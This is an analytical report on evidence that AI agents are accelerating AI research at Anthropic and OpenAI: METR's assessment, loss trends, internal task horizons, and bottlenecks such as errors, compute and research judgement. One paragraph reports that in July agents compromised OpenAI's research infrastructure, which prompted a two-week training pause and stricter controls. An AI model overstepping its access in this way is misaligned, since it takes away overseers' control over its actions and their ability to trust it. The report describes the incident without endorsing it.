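| The same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
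| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. There was no control group, such as a similar company without agents.

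Progress may also have come partly in one jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an online commenter redraws METR's graph with a sudden gain when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fits the points well, though the commenter accepts METR's argument that a jump alone would not explain them. A jump from a larger model would not recur every year, so only a lasting increase in speed would keep adding to progress.

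*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public version therefore lacks the evidence most relevant to a slowdown, including anything METR learned about the time lost to failed experiments, repairs or checking.

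Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to protect information that could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might still disagree even if all of it were published.

The assessment also shows how much can depend on a company's wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds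 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a staff survey as evidence that Anthropic's models were far from automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

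### A sudden fall in OpenAI's training loss

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress, the loss that 13 models reached on a fixed set of its own code, which it kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

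If AI help caused most of the steep fall, errors would be doing little to slow at least one central part of AI research. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. When OpenAI solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. If this is right, the fall is mostly catching up and should slow once the backlog is gone.

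Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from that period as two years of research coming to fruition, which supports part of this account. The timing also fits. But even if there was a backlog of ideas, AI could have made it faster to test and combine them. Results from several more models on the same measure would help to distinguish the explanations, because a backlog can be used up only once.

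### Why internal horizons look so short

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that runaway AI progress was not imminent. He then used the new company data to argue more specifically that benchmarks greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably on real research.

Naam estimates each model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's trend. For the models that the companies were using, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027*, published in 2025, are 111 and 114 times the internal ones. For the best models at the start of September, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes, close to the 10 minutes implied by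 the Weibull curve fitted above.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. With κ at 0.44, the 80% horizon is about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter to a sixth for the models in METR's original study. The gap is still very large at 50% success, where METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times the fitted figure of about 2.2 hours for OpenAI's research.

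Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. But using METR's result for GPT-6 Astra directly makes little difference. If the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's assessment is consistent with this but does not test it, because it measures how fast models improve, not how often agents complete real tasks. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and argues that companies should compete to publish more. Until Anthropic releases comparable success rates, this objection cannot be ruled out, but it cannot be used to defend the benchmark extrapolations either.

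The strongest objection is that some real tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to ensure that every task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it cannot access, or to implement an idea that cannot work. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot reach an 80% success rate, however short the tasks are.

If exactly 20% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, agents would have completed 58% of the shorter possible tasks and 44% of the longer ones. The fitted 80% horizon would rise from 10 minutes to 35, which still leaves a wide gap. Half of all delegated tasks would have to be impossible for the horizon to reach about four and a half hours.

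Differences in how people measure human time could explain more of the gap. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to a project take, and in a small comparison by METR, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know its systems, the same agent would have a much shorter horizon on OpenAI's scale than on METR's. The upper end of that range would account for the whole gap at 50% success. Naam's comparison would then still be a good reason not to read METR's 40 hours as a week of an experienced researcher's work.

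Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. From March to October, the fitted curves show it rising from about 3 minutes to about 10, doubling roughly every 4.3 months, which is only slightly slower than METR's trend. But both horizon estimates are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours, so they are weak evidence for or against a widening gap.

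### Errors, computing power or judgement

The OpenAI records are more consistent with errors adding to researchers' work than with errors setting a fixed limit on their speed. Agents make enough mistakes to need frequent human help, yet researchers keep giving them more work. Median daily use per researcher, at OpenAI's customer prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though more expensive models may explain part of the rise. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day. Spending six minutes reviewing each hour of that work would take a researcher more than four and a half hours a day.

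Researchers still complain of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. It also describes a clear case of one error damaging later work. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. People found the error within a day of release, but repeating an experiment with a comparable mistake could take weeks.

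OpenAI reports that agents are also good at troubleshooting its research systems. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with repair speeding up along with code production.

Some of the most disruptive faults were in the agents' behavior rather than their results. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, or about 4% of a year. Researchers must now work under stricter controls, which may slow them more in the long run than the pause did. OpenAI's measured effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and EconoTimes reports that the company links the rise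 partly to the aftermath of the July incident.

The same restrictions provide unusually direct evidence that computing power is scarce. In one week of August, new security rules cut the computing used for experiments with OpenAI's Astra models by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If the company had been short of good ideas or working code, more of those chips would probably have stood idle.

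Researchers' valuations also suggest that computing power matters more than extra staff. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power. With the exponents used earlier, 0.35 for labour and 0.65 for computing, the headcount answer implies that agents multiply research output by about 1.2, and the computing answer implies about 1.26. These estimates are weak evidence, because the trade was hypothetical and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI had helped them.

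If computing is the scarcer resource, errors that spoil experiments matter most, but none of the published figures measures the share of computing they waste. A company could measure it by recording why researchers repeated or discarded each experiment, although this would miss undetected errors.

Research judgement is the other likely constraint. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". A better test suite would not remove this limit, because the difficulty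 is knowing which experiments to use the chips for.

This limit may not last either. OpenAI's researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, the next major model. One said they had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.
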